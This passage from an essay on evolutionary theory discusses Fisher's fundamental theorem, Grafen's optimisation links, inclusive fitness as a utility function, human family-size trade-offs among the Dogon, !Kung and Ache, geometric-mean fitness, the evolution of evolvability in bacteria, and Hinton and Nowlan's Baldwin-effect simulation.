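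Birch denies that the partial change is the part caused by selection. If it were, selection would always push the average upwards, as Wright thought. But selection changes gene frequencies, the frequencies change the average effects, and the theorem leaves out whatever follows from that. In the dilemma, selection causes the fall as well as the calculated rise. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. This requires counting everyone else's genes, and even the other genes in the same body, as part of an allele's environment. But selection changes that environment whenever it acts, so in cases like the dilemma Okasha's version describes something that can't happen. Ewens uses the theorem more modestly, to identify the part of the change that one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

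### Grafen's maximising agents

Fisher's theorem concerns averages. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify treating individual organisms as maximising agents, in a project he calls Formal Darwinism. His account of selection is an equation of Price's. If w is an individual's number of offspring and p is some quantity that it inherits from its parents, such as how many copies of an allele it has, then

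change in average p = Cov(w, p) / w̄

Cov(w, p) is positive if individuals with more of the trait p tend to have more offspring. Grafen takes the idea of an optimisation problem from economics. The problem consists of a set of possible traits and a quantity to maximise, which is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

Grafen proves four links between natural selection and optimisation. If every individual has the best available trait, selection has no differences in fitness to act on, and no other available trait would spread if it appeared. The converse also holds. If all individuals fall equally short of the best, selection changes nothing for now, but some available trait would spread if it appeared. If some individuals do better than others, each gene's frequency changes by an amount that depends on the gene's covariance with fitness.

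The proofs assume no mutation, that no allele gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm, and that all individuals face the same problem. Grafen's first version, from 2002, also excluded social interaction and any dependence of fitness on frequency. In 2006 he allowed social interaction, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise, but still assumed that fitness does not depend on frequency.

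Birch accepts the proofs but objects that "nothing for selection to act on, and no better trait available" is not what biologists mean by a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell population is stable, although people differ in fitness and a better trait is conceivable. A population can also meet both conditions without being stable. If everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell allele, everyone has the fittest trait, but in the next generation about a quarter will have two copies and a quarter will have none. The links also don't imply that a population out of equilibrium gets closer to the best state, since they hold equally for bacteria whose populations cycle.

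Grafen has discussed these awkward cases and grants that they may cast doubt on the value of the links. He still wrote in 2014 that theory supports a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximisation. Birch thinks this goes further than what Grafen has shown.

Andy Gardner, a biologist who has worked with Grafen, defends the idea of organisms as agents on other grounds. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), a review of a book by Okasha, he argues that Fisher's theorem matters because it identifies the agent, which is the individual organism, and the agent's goal, which is to maximise its fitness, or its inclusive fitness if it interacts with relatives. He thinks critics of the theorem have looked for the wrong thing in it. Biologists need to know the agent and its goal before they can work out what the best trait would be and test the prediction. They don't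 have to believe that any real trait is optimal, and Gardner says none ever quite is. He adds that people are good at solving problems about agents with goals, and so notice effects they would miss if they looked only at gene frequencies.

This is a good defence of a research method, but it means abandoning the claim that selection brings organisms to a maximum. It also depends on identifying the right goal, because assuming the wrong one will lead to wrong predictions.

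### When inclusive fitness works as a utility function

In *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) use a simple model to study that goal. Individuals reproduce asexually and meet in pairs, and some help their partner. Relatedness, r, is the probability that a helper meets a helper minus the probability that a non-helper does. Okasha and Martens work out which type spreads, then replace the organisms with rational players and look for a utility function that leads the players to the same result.

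If helping always costs c and always gives the partner b, inclusive fitness is such a function. Let a player's utility be her own payoff plus r times her partner's. With the numbers from the example of the sisters (r = ½, b = 3 and c = 1), helping raises her utility by rb − c, or 0.5, whatever her partner does. Rational players therefore help in exactly the cases where Hamilton's rule predicts that helping will spread. (Other utility functions give the same result, so even here inclusive fitness is not the only quantity that organisms behave as if they were maximising.)

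Inclusive fitness can fail as a utility function when costs and benefits aren't additive. An example is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 against a defector and by 2 against a cooperator. If relatedness, r, is one-half and p is the share of cooperators in the population, a cooperator can expect 1.5 + 1.5p offspring and a defector 1 + 2p. Cooperators therefore do better whenever p is below 1, and selection eliminates defection. Rational players who valued their partner's payoff at half their own would defect against a cooperator, for a utility of 5 instead of 4.5, and cooperate against a defector, for 2.5 instead of 1.5. At equilibrium they would cooperate two-thirds of the time. A biologist who assumed that organisms maximise inclusive fitness in this sense would therefore wrongly expect a third of choices to be defections.

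A different utility function, which Grafen suggested in 1979, gives the right answer throughout this model. It gives weight r to the payoff the player would get if her partner made the same choice as she does, and weight 1 − r to the payoff she actually gets. When r is one-half, cooperating and defecting are both worth 3 against a cooperator. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 1, so universal cooperation is the equilibrium. Okasha and Martens leave open whether this function also works in more complicated populations. They also assume that r stays constant while the population evolves. If r changed, the supposed goal would change too, and almost any behaviour would fit a goal that is free to change.

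Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, study a population in which relatedness arises from where individuals live. The population occupies infinitely many patches, each with room for the same number of adults. Adults reproduce asexually, some of the young move to other patches, and the young compete for the places of adults that have died. The number of adults never changes, so average fitness is always one and selection can't raise it. Lehmann and colleagues ask which strategies no mutant can invade, and whether individuals with such a strategy behave as if they had a goal.

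They find no simple goal that works in general. An uninvadable strategy maximises the average fitness of all members of a lineage in its home patch, over all the generations until the lineage dies out there. This average is a property of an inherited type and doesn't correspond to any individual's choice in one generation. The goal "my own fitness plus my neighbours' fitness, weighted by relatedness" matches the outcome only for some kinds of interaction.

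A goal does appear if selection is weak, meaning that the trait has only a small effect on reproduction. The trait must also affect either fertility or survival, but not both, and must not affect how likely the young are to leave. Individuals then behave as if they cared about three things: their own payoff, the payoff if everyone in the group acted as they do, and how far they are ahead of their neighbours. Lehmann and colleagues call these selfishness, Kantian morality and rivalry. Their weights depend on what share of the young leave. For a trait that affects fertility, in patches of two adults where one dies at a time and half the young leave, the weights are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. If all the young leave, only the individual's own payoff counts. If fewer leave, neighbours are more closely related but also compete more often for the same places, so the other two concerns also count.

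### Is fitness the target of selection or a measure of it?

Even where average fitness rises, it may be misleading to say that selection aims at fitness. Sotala argues that the target is the trait, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours it. He imagines breeding peppered moths because he likes light ones. Their colour depends on a single gene with a light and a dark allele. He starts with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, so the light allele has a frequency of 60%. He breeds from all the light moths, the three-quarters of the intermediate ones that look light enough to him, and half of the dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the 120 light alleles leave 5,400 copies and the 80 dark alleles leave 2,600. The light allele's fitness is therefore 45 copies per original allele, compared with 32.5 for the dark allele, and the light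 allele's frequency rises to 67.5%.

Average fitness will now rise too, since moths with more light alleles are more likely to breed. But it would be odd to say Sotala was breeding for fitness when he was breeding for lightness. Whatever trait he had chosen, its alleles would have counted as the fittest, because the calculation measures how likely their carriers are to breed. The equations would be the same if birds did the choosing. In England, predation by birds favoured light moths until factory soot blackened the trees, then dark moths, and then light ones again after the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that selection targets a changing series of traits rather than a single one.

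Leo Gao, commenting on Sotala's essay, accepts the arithmetic and agrees that lightness is the natural description of the breeder's goal. But he denies that the birds' case is the same. The breeder first picks a colour, possibly at random, and then arranges the moths' circumstances so that this colour has the highest fitness. In the wild the circumstances come first, and the colour that best helps moths survive and reproduce in them spreads. Gao therefore thinks survival and reproduction are closer to what selection optimises than any rule about colour.

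If soot blackened the trees around the breeder's shed, he would go on choosing light moths, but selection by birds would switch to favouring dark ones. To predict that switch, we would need to know which colour helps a moth survive, not just which colours selection had favoured so far. To that extent Gao is right, provided we measure a moth's survival and reproduction against those of its rivals.

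## Why does selection not simply favour the largest families?

Animals do not always breed as fast as their bodies allow, even though selection favours whatever leaves more descendants than its rivals. Some birds will lay another egg if someone takes one from the nest, so they could have laid more in the first place. Human families are also smaller than they could be. Even in societies without modern contraception, women rarely average more than eight births.

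### Lack's clutches

In the 1940s, the ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay as many eggs as the number of chicks they can feed, on average. Earlier biologists had explained the number of eggs by the needs of the species. They thought that where more birds died, each pair laid more eggs to keep up the population. Lack argued that selection acts on individuals, so pairs that raised fewer chicks than they could for the sake of the species would leave fewer descendants than pairs that didn't.

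The same reasoning applies to any parents with limited food, time and energy. Suppose each of n children survives to adulthood with probability 1 − n/10. The expected number of survivors is then n × (1 − n/10).

| Births | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each child survives | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Expected survivors | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

If an only child has a 90% chance of surviving and each additional child lowers every sibling's chance by ten percentage points, five births leave 2.5 survivors on average, while eight leave only 1.6, the same as two. The fifth child adds 0.5 expected survivors but reduces the expected number of surviving siblings by 0.4. A sixth would add 0.4 and reduce that number by 0.5. Five births are therefore best for the parents' fitness, but each child would be more likely to survive in a smaller family.

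Biologists call this the trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, where quality includes reproductive success as well as survival. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* sets out the theory that parents who have more offspring can invest less in each, that offspring who receive more investment reproduce more successfully, and that a mother's fitness depends on both how many of her offspring breed and how successfully they do so.

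Lack tested his idea by moving newly hatched chicks between nests, so that some parents had more chicks to feed than they had hatched and others had fewer. If he was right, parents left with their original number should raise the most. Biologists have since repeated the experiment with many species, and *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) describes the results as mixed. Sometimes the original brood does best, but sometimes an enlarged or even a reduced one does. Kestrels given extra chicks raise more young that year, but they are less likely to live to breed again, and their lifetime fitness is lower.

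Lack's calculation was about a single brood, and both the table above and Becker's economic model of the family also treat the children as if they all arrived at once. But women usually have one child at a time over many years, and can stop, slow down or start late.

### Good times and bad times

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. Suppose one type of animal has large broods and leaves 4 surviving offspring in a generation with plenty of food, but only 0.5 in a generation with a drought. Another type has small broods and always leaves 1.8. If good and bad generations alternate, the first type averages 2.25 offspring per generation, more than the second type's 1.8. But after two generations, one founder of the first type has 4 × 0.5 = 2 descendants, while a founder of the second has 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. After ten generations, the numbers are 32 and about 357.

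The ordinary average is misleading because populations grow by multiplication. The right average is the geometric mean, the constant number of offspring per generation that would lead to the same final total. For the first type this is √(4 × 0.5), or about 1.41. *Taming fitness* (Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat, 2020) gives the example of an individual that has two offspring, each of which has four. That makes eight grand-offspring, as if each generation had multiplied by √8, or about 2.83, rather than by the ordinary average of 3. The paper adds that averaging the logarithms gives the same answer. A single very bad generation therefore greatly lowers the geometric mean, and one in which a whole type leaves no offspring reduces it to zero.

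This only matters if bad conditions strike most of the large-brood animals at once. If half of them had good conditions and half had bad conditions in every generation, the type would multiply by 2.25 each generation and outcompete its rivals.

Uncertainty can also favour larger families. Parents who can't tell which of their children will die may do best to have more than they can comfortably feed. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder mention this as one reason parents often have more children than they seem able to support.

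### Starting later, helping and inheriting

When children are born also matters. Suppose some women each raise 2.5 daughters around the age of 20, while others each raise 3 around the age of 30, and their daughters do the same. After sixty years, the early mothers have had three generations of descendants and the late mothers two. The youngest generation numbers 2.5³, or 15.6, for each original early mother and 3², or 9, for each late one, even though the early mothers had smaller families. But if only a third of the daughters live to have children, each early mother leaves 0.83 surviving daughters and her line declines, while each late mother leaves exactly one and her line holds steady. Having fewer children sooner is an advantage in a growing population, but not in one of constant size.

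A woman who delays her first birth can also make up for the lost time. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado studied the Ache, a people of Paraguay who lived by hunting and gathering until the 1970s. Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell, in *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history*, report that heavier Ache women had their next child sooner than lighter women did. A girl who grows for longer before having children can therefore expect to have them closer together, but she has fewer years left and may die before she starts. Hill and Hurtado calculated the age at which these effects balance, and it was close to the observed age at first birth, 17.5. A similar calculation for the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari, gave 19, which also fitted. However, the model predicted that Ache women would be heavier at that age than they were.

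Women can also raise their fitness after their last birth. Chimpanzees stop having young by about 40 and rarely live much longer, but a forager woman who reaches 45 can expect about another twenty years. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes argues that women evolved to live this long because grandmothers help feed their grandchildren. Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, much of the dry-season food is deep tubers and hard-shelled fruits and nuts, which adults can collect in large amounts but children can't. Blurton Jones (2024) reports in *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography and Evolutionary Ecology* that children obtain only about half their daily calories themselves before about age 15. When a Hadza mother is nursing a baby, the growth of her older children correlates with the hours their grandmother works, not with the mother's own hours.

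By Hamilton's rule, selection favours a woman giving up a child of her own only if her help adds more than two grandchildren, because a grandchild is half as closely related to her as a child. Hill and Hurtado found that Ache grandmothers helped far too little to make up for having no more children, but Ache women supplied only 13% of the calories people ate. Hawkes replies that women stop having children at about the same age as chimpanzees, and that we need to explain why they live so long afterwards. If a woman couldn't have had more children anyway, even modest help could lead selection to favour a longer life.

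Other evidence on grandmothers is mixed. Beverly Strassmann has studied the Dogon, millet farmers in Mali, since 1986. In *Cooperation and Competition in a Cliff-Dwelling People* (2011), she reports that young Dogon children were about twice as likely to die if their father's mother was alive, perhaps because frail old women eat more than they produce. The mother's mother made no clear difference. Strassmann also notes that only 6 of the 17 studies in an influential review of helpers took account of wealth, even though a prosperous family may have both longer-lived grandmothers and healthier children.

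Where parents leave land or livestock to their sons, more sons means less for each. The anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder studied this among the Kipsigis, Kenyan farmers and cattle keepers whose sons need animals to marry. She found that brothers reduced one another's reproductive success. Daughters, who don't inherit, did no worse with more sisters and in some cases did better. Ruth Mace found much the same among other herders in East Africa.

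A land reform in rural Ethiopia was closer to an experiment. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children in families that still inherited their land, but siblings made little difference in families where the government had redistributed it.

Suppose a herder divides his cattle equally among six surviving sons, and each son can raise two children. His neighbour has four sons, who can each raise 3.5 on average. The first man has more sons but fewer grandchildren, 12 compared with 14. Mathematical models support the idea that this trade-off could favour smaller families. In practice, parents have more often had many children and treated them unequally, for instance by leaving everything to the eldest son. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder explain that a man can't know how many of his sons will live to inherit, and that a younger son can replace an heir who dies.

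### Birth spacing among the !Kung

Anthropologists can't move babies from one family to another, so they have to compare existing families. The demographer Nancy Howell had found that !Kung women typically gave birth about four years apart. Nicholas Blurton Jones, who had begun by studying bird behaviour, suspected that this spacing was the !Kung equivalent of Lack's clutch. A !Kung mother walks long distances carrying food and any child too young to keep up. Blurton Jones and Richard Sibly modelled how her load would grow if her births came closer together. Blurton Jones (2016) opens *Inter-birth intervals* with a !Kung saying that a woman who has one child after another has a permanent backache.

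In 1986 Blurton Jones tested the idea against records of !Kung births and child deaths. Child mortality was so much higher with short birth intervals that intervals of around four years left the most survivors. A woman who halves the interval can have about twice as many children in the same period, so the longer interval leaves more survivors only if it more than doubles each child's chance of survival.

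Other researchers have not confirmed it. Renee Pennington and Henry Harpending studied !Kung women's lifetime births and found no sign that women who had more children lost a larger share of them. Harpending also suggested that !Kung women had few children because of sexually transmitted diseases, which became more common when herders arrived in the 1950s. If so, the long intervals between births might not be an adaptation. Ache women averaged 8.3 births and Hadza women 6.2, compared with about 5 for !Kung women.

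Hill and Hurtado found that Ache children also died more often after short birth intervals, after allowing for the mother's age and weight and the early death of a previous baby. But the effect was much too weak to make the observed intervals the best ones for fitness. By their figures, Ache women would have had higher fitness if they had had children faster.

### The Dogon and 27 African countries

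The best evidence for a peak like the one in the table comes from the Dogon. In 2002 Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie compared the number of live births each woman had had with the number of her children who had reached the age of ten. The number of survivors peaked at 4.1 (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 4.8), at 10.5 births. The most common number of births was ten, so the typical woman was close to the peak.

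However, the curve was nearly flat. Women with ten or eleven births had no significantly greater reproductive success than women with six. The sample was also small, with 167 women according to *Quality-quantity tradeoff of human offspring in adverse environment*.

Strassmann's other work supports the idea that Dogon children compete with one another. In a study that followed 176 children for eight years, each additional child under about ten in the extended family raised the odds of a child's death by 26%. Children with more siblings by the same mother also grew more slowly.

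A much larger study found the cost but not the peak. Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012), in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, used national surveys from 27 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, covering 101,195 mothers and 163,827 births. They compared children whose mothers were alike in height, education, wealth and other respects. For every additional birth a mother had had, the odds that each child would reach the age of five were 14% lower. (The odds are the number of children who survive for each one who dies.)

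That isn't a strong reason to have fewer children. Suppose a child's odds of survival are 4 to 1 in a family with six births, and each further birth lowers them by 14%.

| Births | 6 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each child survives | 80% | 77% | 69% | 54% | 47% |
| Expected survivors | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

Each birth endangers the mother's other children, but the number of births that leaves the most survivors can still be very high. Lawson and colleagues calculated this number for Mali, where nearly a quarter of children died before the age of five. It was about 14 for tall, educated women in rich urban households and about 19 for short, uneducated women in poor rural ones. These figures extend the trend far beyond the data, since fewer than one mother in twenty had had more than ten births. Even if they are inaccurate, they show that most women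 had far fewer births than would leave the most children alive at age five.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found the same pattern when they reviewed research on societies that had not yet gone through the modern fall in birth and death rates. Large families often lose a larger share of their children, but only the Dogon study found that the number of surviving children fell among women with the most births.

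### Why the trade-off looks weak

Each extra birth may do more harm than it appears to. A rich woman can have more children than a poor one and also feed each of them better, so comparing the two makes extra births look harmless. But in the African surveys, adjusting for differences between mothers slightly reduced the estimated harm, from 16% to 14% per birth. Unmeasured differences, such as how much help a mother gets from relatives, might still hide some of it.

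The figures could also be too high, because deaths can lead to births. Parents who lose a baby often have another, and parents who expect to lose one may have an extra child in advance. When Lawson and colleagues allowed for births that came after the child in question, the estimated increase in the child's risk of dying fell to 10% per birth. Twins and children born soon after a sibling were also more likely to die. The most natural explanation is that siblings compete for their parents' care.

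Lawson and colleagues think that most of the deaths in their data had causes that parents could do little about, such as malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea. If a child is as likely to catch malaria in a family of four as in a family of eight, having fewer children does not protect them from it. If so, family size should matter more, relative to other risks, in countries where fewer children die, and it did. Each extra birth lowered the odds of survival by 11% in Chad and by 19% in Lesotho, where fewer children die. The Dogon seem to be an exception, because they have both high mortality and a strong effect of family size. But Strassmann followed the children in her study over time and measured more about their circumstances than most researchers, so other studies may have missed a real effect.

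Help from children and other relatives can also make a large family easier to support. Among the Maya of Yucatán, by the time children left home to marry, girls had produced 94% of what they had consumed, and boys 80%. Hill and Hurtado suggest that relatives' help may even make it harder for researchers to detect the harm of having too many children too quickly. If a grandmother goes to help whichever daughter has done this, the children survive and the daughter's mistake doesn't appear in the data.

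The most important reason may be that women's bodies already prevent the riskiest births. Women are less likely to conceive when they are undernourished, overworked or breastfeeding intensively, which is also when another baby would be most likely to die or to endanger the mother. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder accept that the trade-off shaped these features of human reproduction and the tendency to have one baby at a time. They doubt only that it explains why some women have more children than others within the limits these features set. If they are right, selection did act against the fastest possible breeding, mainly through women's bodies rather than through judgements about how many children to have. Within those limits, women with more births usually did leave more surviving children.

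### How many generations should count?

The answer can depend on when we stop counting. The herder with six sons has more children than his neighbour but fewer grandchildren. The African surveys counted children who had reached the age of five and the Dogon study those who had reached ten, so neither could detect a disadvantage that appeared later, when brothers divided an inheritance. Researchers often have to use whatever they can count. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* distinguishes such measurements from the underlying fitness they are meant to estimate, which doesn't depend on what data are available.

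Doulcier and colleagues argue that counting as many generations as possible fails too, and they use a game to explain why. One coin nearly always lands heads, another nearly always lands tails, and a player earns a point for every head. If a die is rolled before each toss to choose the coin, she will score on about half of the tosses in the long run. If the die is rolled only once, to choose the coin for the whole game, she will score on nearly all of the tosses or hardly any. The average over both coins is still one-half, but it is a bad forecast of any one game.

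The coins represent forests, and the player is a type of peppered moth. If factories open and close repeatedly, the trees keep alternating between dark and light, and a dark moth's average success across both kinds of forest is a sensible forecast. If a factory blackens the trees permanently, that average is a poor forecast because it includes light forests that the moth's descendants will never see.

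Waiting long enough for such changes to reverse creates a different problem. Over that time, mutation will make some descendants of dark moths light and some descendants of light moths dark. Eventually the long-run growth rate of a lineage is the same whichever type it started with. A forecast may then be accurate, but it can't distinguish the two types, and distinguishing them was the purpose of measuring fitness.

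Organisms also change the conditions their descendants will live in. After someone clears a forest, weeds do better than ferns, but the weeds help form soil in which the ferns can later return. To compare their fitness, we would have to follow whole cycles of clearing and regrowth. On a much larger scale, cyanobacteria oxygenated the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, and no one could have predicted mammals from the bacteria's success before then.

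None of this prevents natural selection, which doesn't depend on anybody's forecast. But it does mean that no single number measures an organism's success over all future time. Doulcier and colleagues recommend measuring fitness over a middle range, long enough to include the conditions that regularly recur but short enough that mutation doesn't blur the types. For the herders, this would mean counting at least as far as grandchildren, because the disadvantage of dividing the cattle first appears in how many children the sons can raise. Counting fifty generations ahead would be of little use, because by then their descendants might not keep cattle at all.

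## Can selection favour the ability to adapt?

If a herder's descendants stop keeping cattle, an inherited rule for dividing a herd will be useless to them, but an ability to work out what to do in new conditions will still be useful. Selection for the ability to find good responses, instead of for one fixed response, is second-order optimisation.

The ability to adapt can belong to a lineage or to an individual. Biologists call a lineage evolvable if its members tend to produce offspring with useful new variations. Bacteria that often mutate into a form that resists an antibiotic are evolvable, although no single bacterium learns anything. An individual can adapt within its own lifetime if it can learn or plan, and so change what it does. A rat that falls ill after trying a new food and never touches it again has learned, even though its genes have not changed.

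A trait that raises fitness indirectly isn't necessarily an ability to adapt. Thick fur saves a fox energy that she can put into milk, which keeps more of her cubs alive. But the fur is still a fixed response to cold, and it becomes a burden if the climate warms. The term "second-order selection" can be confusing here, because geneticists use it for indirect selection in general. *Wanted* (Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an allele that has no effect of its own, and so doesn't help its carriers adapt, but becomes more common because it lies close to a useful one.

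### Bacteria that fell behind and then won

Since 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory has been growing populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and freezing samples. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived bacteria from generation 500 of one population, when several types were competing. Some already carried two mutations, in the genes topA and rbs, that had spread to the whole population by generation 1,500. Woods and colleagues called these bacteria the eventual winners and the others the eventual losers.

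Two clones from the side that eventually won competed against two from the side that eventually lost. All four were 13–23% fitter than the experiment's ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the winners would have died out in about another 350 generations.

The winners might simply have been lucky to get a very good mutation in time. To test this, Woods and colleagues replayed this part of the experiment, starting ten new populations from each of the four clones and letting them evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two sides had coexisted. Half the founders of each population carried a harmless marker. When a useful mutation spread, the proportion of marked cells changed, and the speed of the change showed roughly how useful the mutation was. The first mutations to spread raised the winners' fitness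 by 1.8 percentage points more than the losers', which still left the winners about 4.5% behind. By the end the winners were about 2.1% ahead on average, though not every descendant of a winner could beat every descendant of a loser.

At least part of the explanation lies in the gene topA, which affects how DNA coils and so how active many other genes are. Both sides had a mutation in topA, at different but neighbouring points. In the original population, the winners' next big improvement was a mutation in another regulatory gene, spoT. Mutations in spoT appeared in 6 of the winners' 20 replays and in none of the losers' 20. When Woods and colleagues inserted the original spoT mutation directly, it greatly helped a winning clone but had no significant effect on a losing one. They then combined it with each version of topA in the ancestral strain and found that the losers' version removed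 most or all of its benefit. The losers' quick improvement in topA therefore left them with little to gain from the later one in spoT. The winners showed no sign of mutating faster, since four sequenced descendants from each side had similar totals of new mutations, 16 and 15.

Less fit bacteria may also have more room to improve. *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* (Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a general pattern in microbes that fitter genotypes tend to be less evolvable. This could help explain why the winners caught up, but not why they overtook the losers.

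### Is evolvability an adaptation or a by-product?

The winners' evolvability was probably an accident rather than an adaptation, which is a trait that selection has built because of what the trait does. Their topA mutation made them grow faster straight away, by about 13% when Lenski's group put it into the ancestor, and it happened to leave them able to benefit from a later spoT mutation. Selection then favoured the lineage in which this had happened. Biologists disagree about whether selection can also build up evolvability step by step.

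Lynch (2007), in *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity*, argues that biologists are too ready to see adaptations. He argues that evolvability may be only a by-product of lower-level processes such as mutation and genetic drift (random changes in allele frequencies). Mutation rates give him some support. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection favours a lower rate in a well-adapted population. Drift interferes less with selection in large populations, so Lynch predicts the lowest rates there. According to Weinreich and colleagues, this fits the pattern across cellular life, with an r² of about 0.8. If Lynch is right, mutation continues because selection can't reduce it further, not because it may be useful later.

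Wagner (2022) points out a difficulty with the idea that selection builds evolvability. A mutation that makes its carriers more evolvable does not necessarily raise their fitness, and selection can favour it only after further mutations occur. These further mutations are rare, often fewer than one each time a cell copies its genome.

In asexual organisms, selection can favour a mutator, an allele that raises the mutation rate. Suppose a mutator lowers fitness by 1% on average, but one of its carriers gets a mutation that raises fitness by 10%. Bacteria copy their whole genome when they divide, so that cell's descendants inherit both the mutator and the useful mutation. After 100 generations, its line has grown about 5,000-fold relative to cells with neither. Weinreich and colleagues report that mutators often take over populations of asexual microbes in new laboratory environments, while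 alleles that lower the mutation rate often take over in populations that are already well adapted.

Sex separates a mutator from the mutations it causes. If a mutator and a useful mutation it caused are on different chromosomes, and mates don't carry the mutator, only half of the offspring who inherit the mutation also inherit the mutator. After ten generations, fewer than one in a thousand copies of the mutation are still found with the mutator. Selection for this sort of evolvability should therefore be much weaker in humans than in bacteria.

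Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, tested whether selection could produce something more specific than a high mutation rate. Their bacteria, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, had to switch repeatedly between two forms, one that makes cellulose and grows in a mat on the surface of the liquid, and one that makes no cellulose. They could switch only by mutating. Each of four populations contained eight lineages. If a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, it died and a copy of a surviving lineage replaced it.

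One population died out, and two evolved mutation rates at least 300 times higher across the whole genome. In the fourth, a lineage evolved a kind of genetic switch, in which a stretch of seven DNA letters could be repeated or lost. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters scramble the rest of the gene and disable it. Losing them restores the gene. Repeats also make this kind of copying error more likely. The mutation rate at this site rose about 10,000-fold, and the share of lineages that died at each change of form fell from 26% to 10%.

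Selection could prepare the bacteria for the next change without foresight. Each mutation that changed a lineage's form spread because that form was needed at the time. Some of these mutations made the next change easier, while others made it harder or impossible, and lineages with the second kind tended to die out. This could work only because the same two demands kept returning. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found a similar limit in self-replicating computer programs. Evolution changed which mutations were likely to be useful, and some of these changes helped the programs adapt quickly to environments their ancestors had met before. In entirely new environments, a higher overall mutation rate helped instead.

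This experiment is good evidence that selection can make evolvability an adaptation, but it doesn't show how often this has happened in nature. Barnett and colleagues call their conditions contrived and say such strict selection between lineages is probably rare, although bacteria that have to keep escaping a host's immune system may face something like it. Many of these bacteria have similar switches.

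*Beyond Darwin*, an interview on evolvability, suggests that it may also be a by-product of the body's ability to adjust to its conditions. For example, if muscles and blood vessels grow to fit whatever bones they are next to, a mutation that lengthens a leg bone can produce a working leg without separate mutations for the other parts. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) used simulations to show that evolvability can increase without any pressure to adapt, because evolvable lineages spread more quickly into new ways of life. So Lynch may be right about most evolvability, even though Barnett and colleagues found a clear exception.

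### How learning can guide evolution

Learning doesn't face the difficulty that sex creates for mutators, because a learner benefits in her own lifetime, while she still has the alleles that helped her learn. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others argued in the 1890s that learning can also affect the direction of evolution, even though what an individual learns isn't written into her genes. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

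Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated the effect with a simulation. Each organism has 20 genes, each controlling one possible connection in a simple brain. Each gene has one of three alleles: 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? leaves it as a switch that the organism can set. Only one arrangement is useful, which we can take to be all 20 connections present. Having 19 of them is no better than having none.

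Without learning, evolution would have to come across one arrangement among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, with nothing to indicate that it was getting close. With learning, an organism sets all its switches at random, and if the result isn't the right arrangement it tries again. It can make 1,000 guesses in its lifetime. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gives the rule for its fitness if it succeeds after g guesses:

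fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g) / 1,000

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one that succeeds at once has a fitness of almost 20. A single 0 rules out success. For organisms with no 0s, the rule implies these averages:

| Genes left to learning | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a guess is right | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 512 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 4 | certain |
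| Average fitness | 7.9 | 11.6 | 15.2 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 20.0 |

An organism with ten 1s and ten switches therefore does far better than most, and each replacement of a switch with a 1 improves its descendants' chances. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

The simulation starts with 1,000 organisms. Half of the alleles are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. Only about three organisms have no 0s, and Belew calculates that about two will find the right arrangement. Those that find it are much more likely than the others to become parents. Offspring inherit a mix of their parents' genes but none of the settings that the parents discovered. In a similar summary of the model, *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the 0s are gone by about generation 20, leaving roughly 55% 1s and 45%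 ?s. By then about 20,000 organisms have lived, compared with about a million possible arrangements. Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's simulation never solved the problem.

Hinton and Nowlan explain the remaining ?s by saying that an organism with only a few switches soon finds the right settings, so there is little advantage in replacing the last ones. The table supports this for the last two switches, but 45% of the 20 genes, or nine, are still ?s, and replacing one of those nine would raise average fitness by nearly a third. Another likely reason is that the simulation has no mutation. If the early successes all had a ? at some gene, their descendants may have had no 1 to replace it with.

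Real genes don't each control one connection, and real learning is rarely random guessing. Hinton and Nowlan also admit that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would have trouble finding a good solution without learning. If each correct gene were useful by itself, selection could accumulate the correct genes one at a time without learning.

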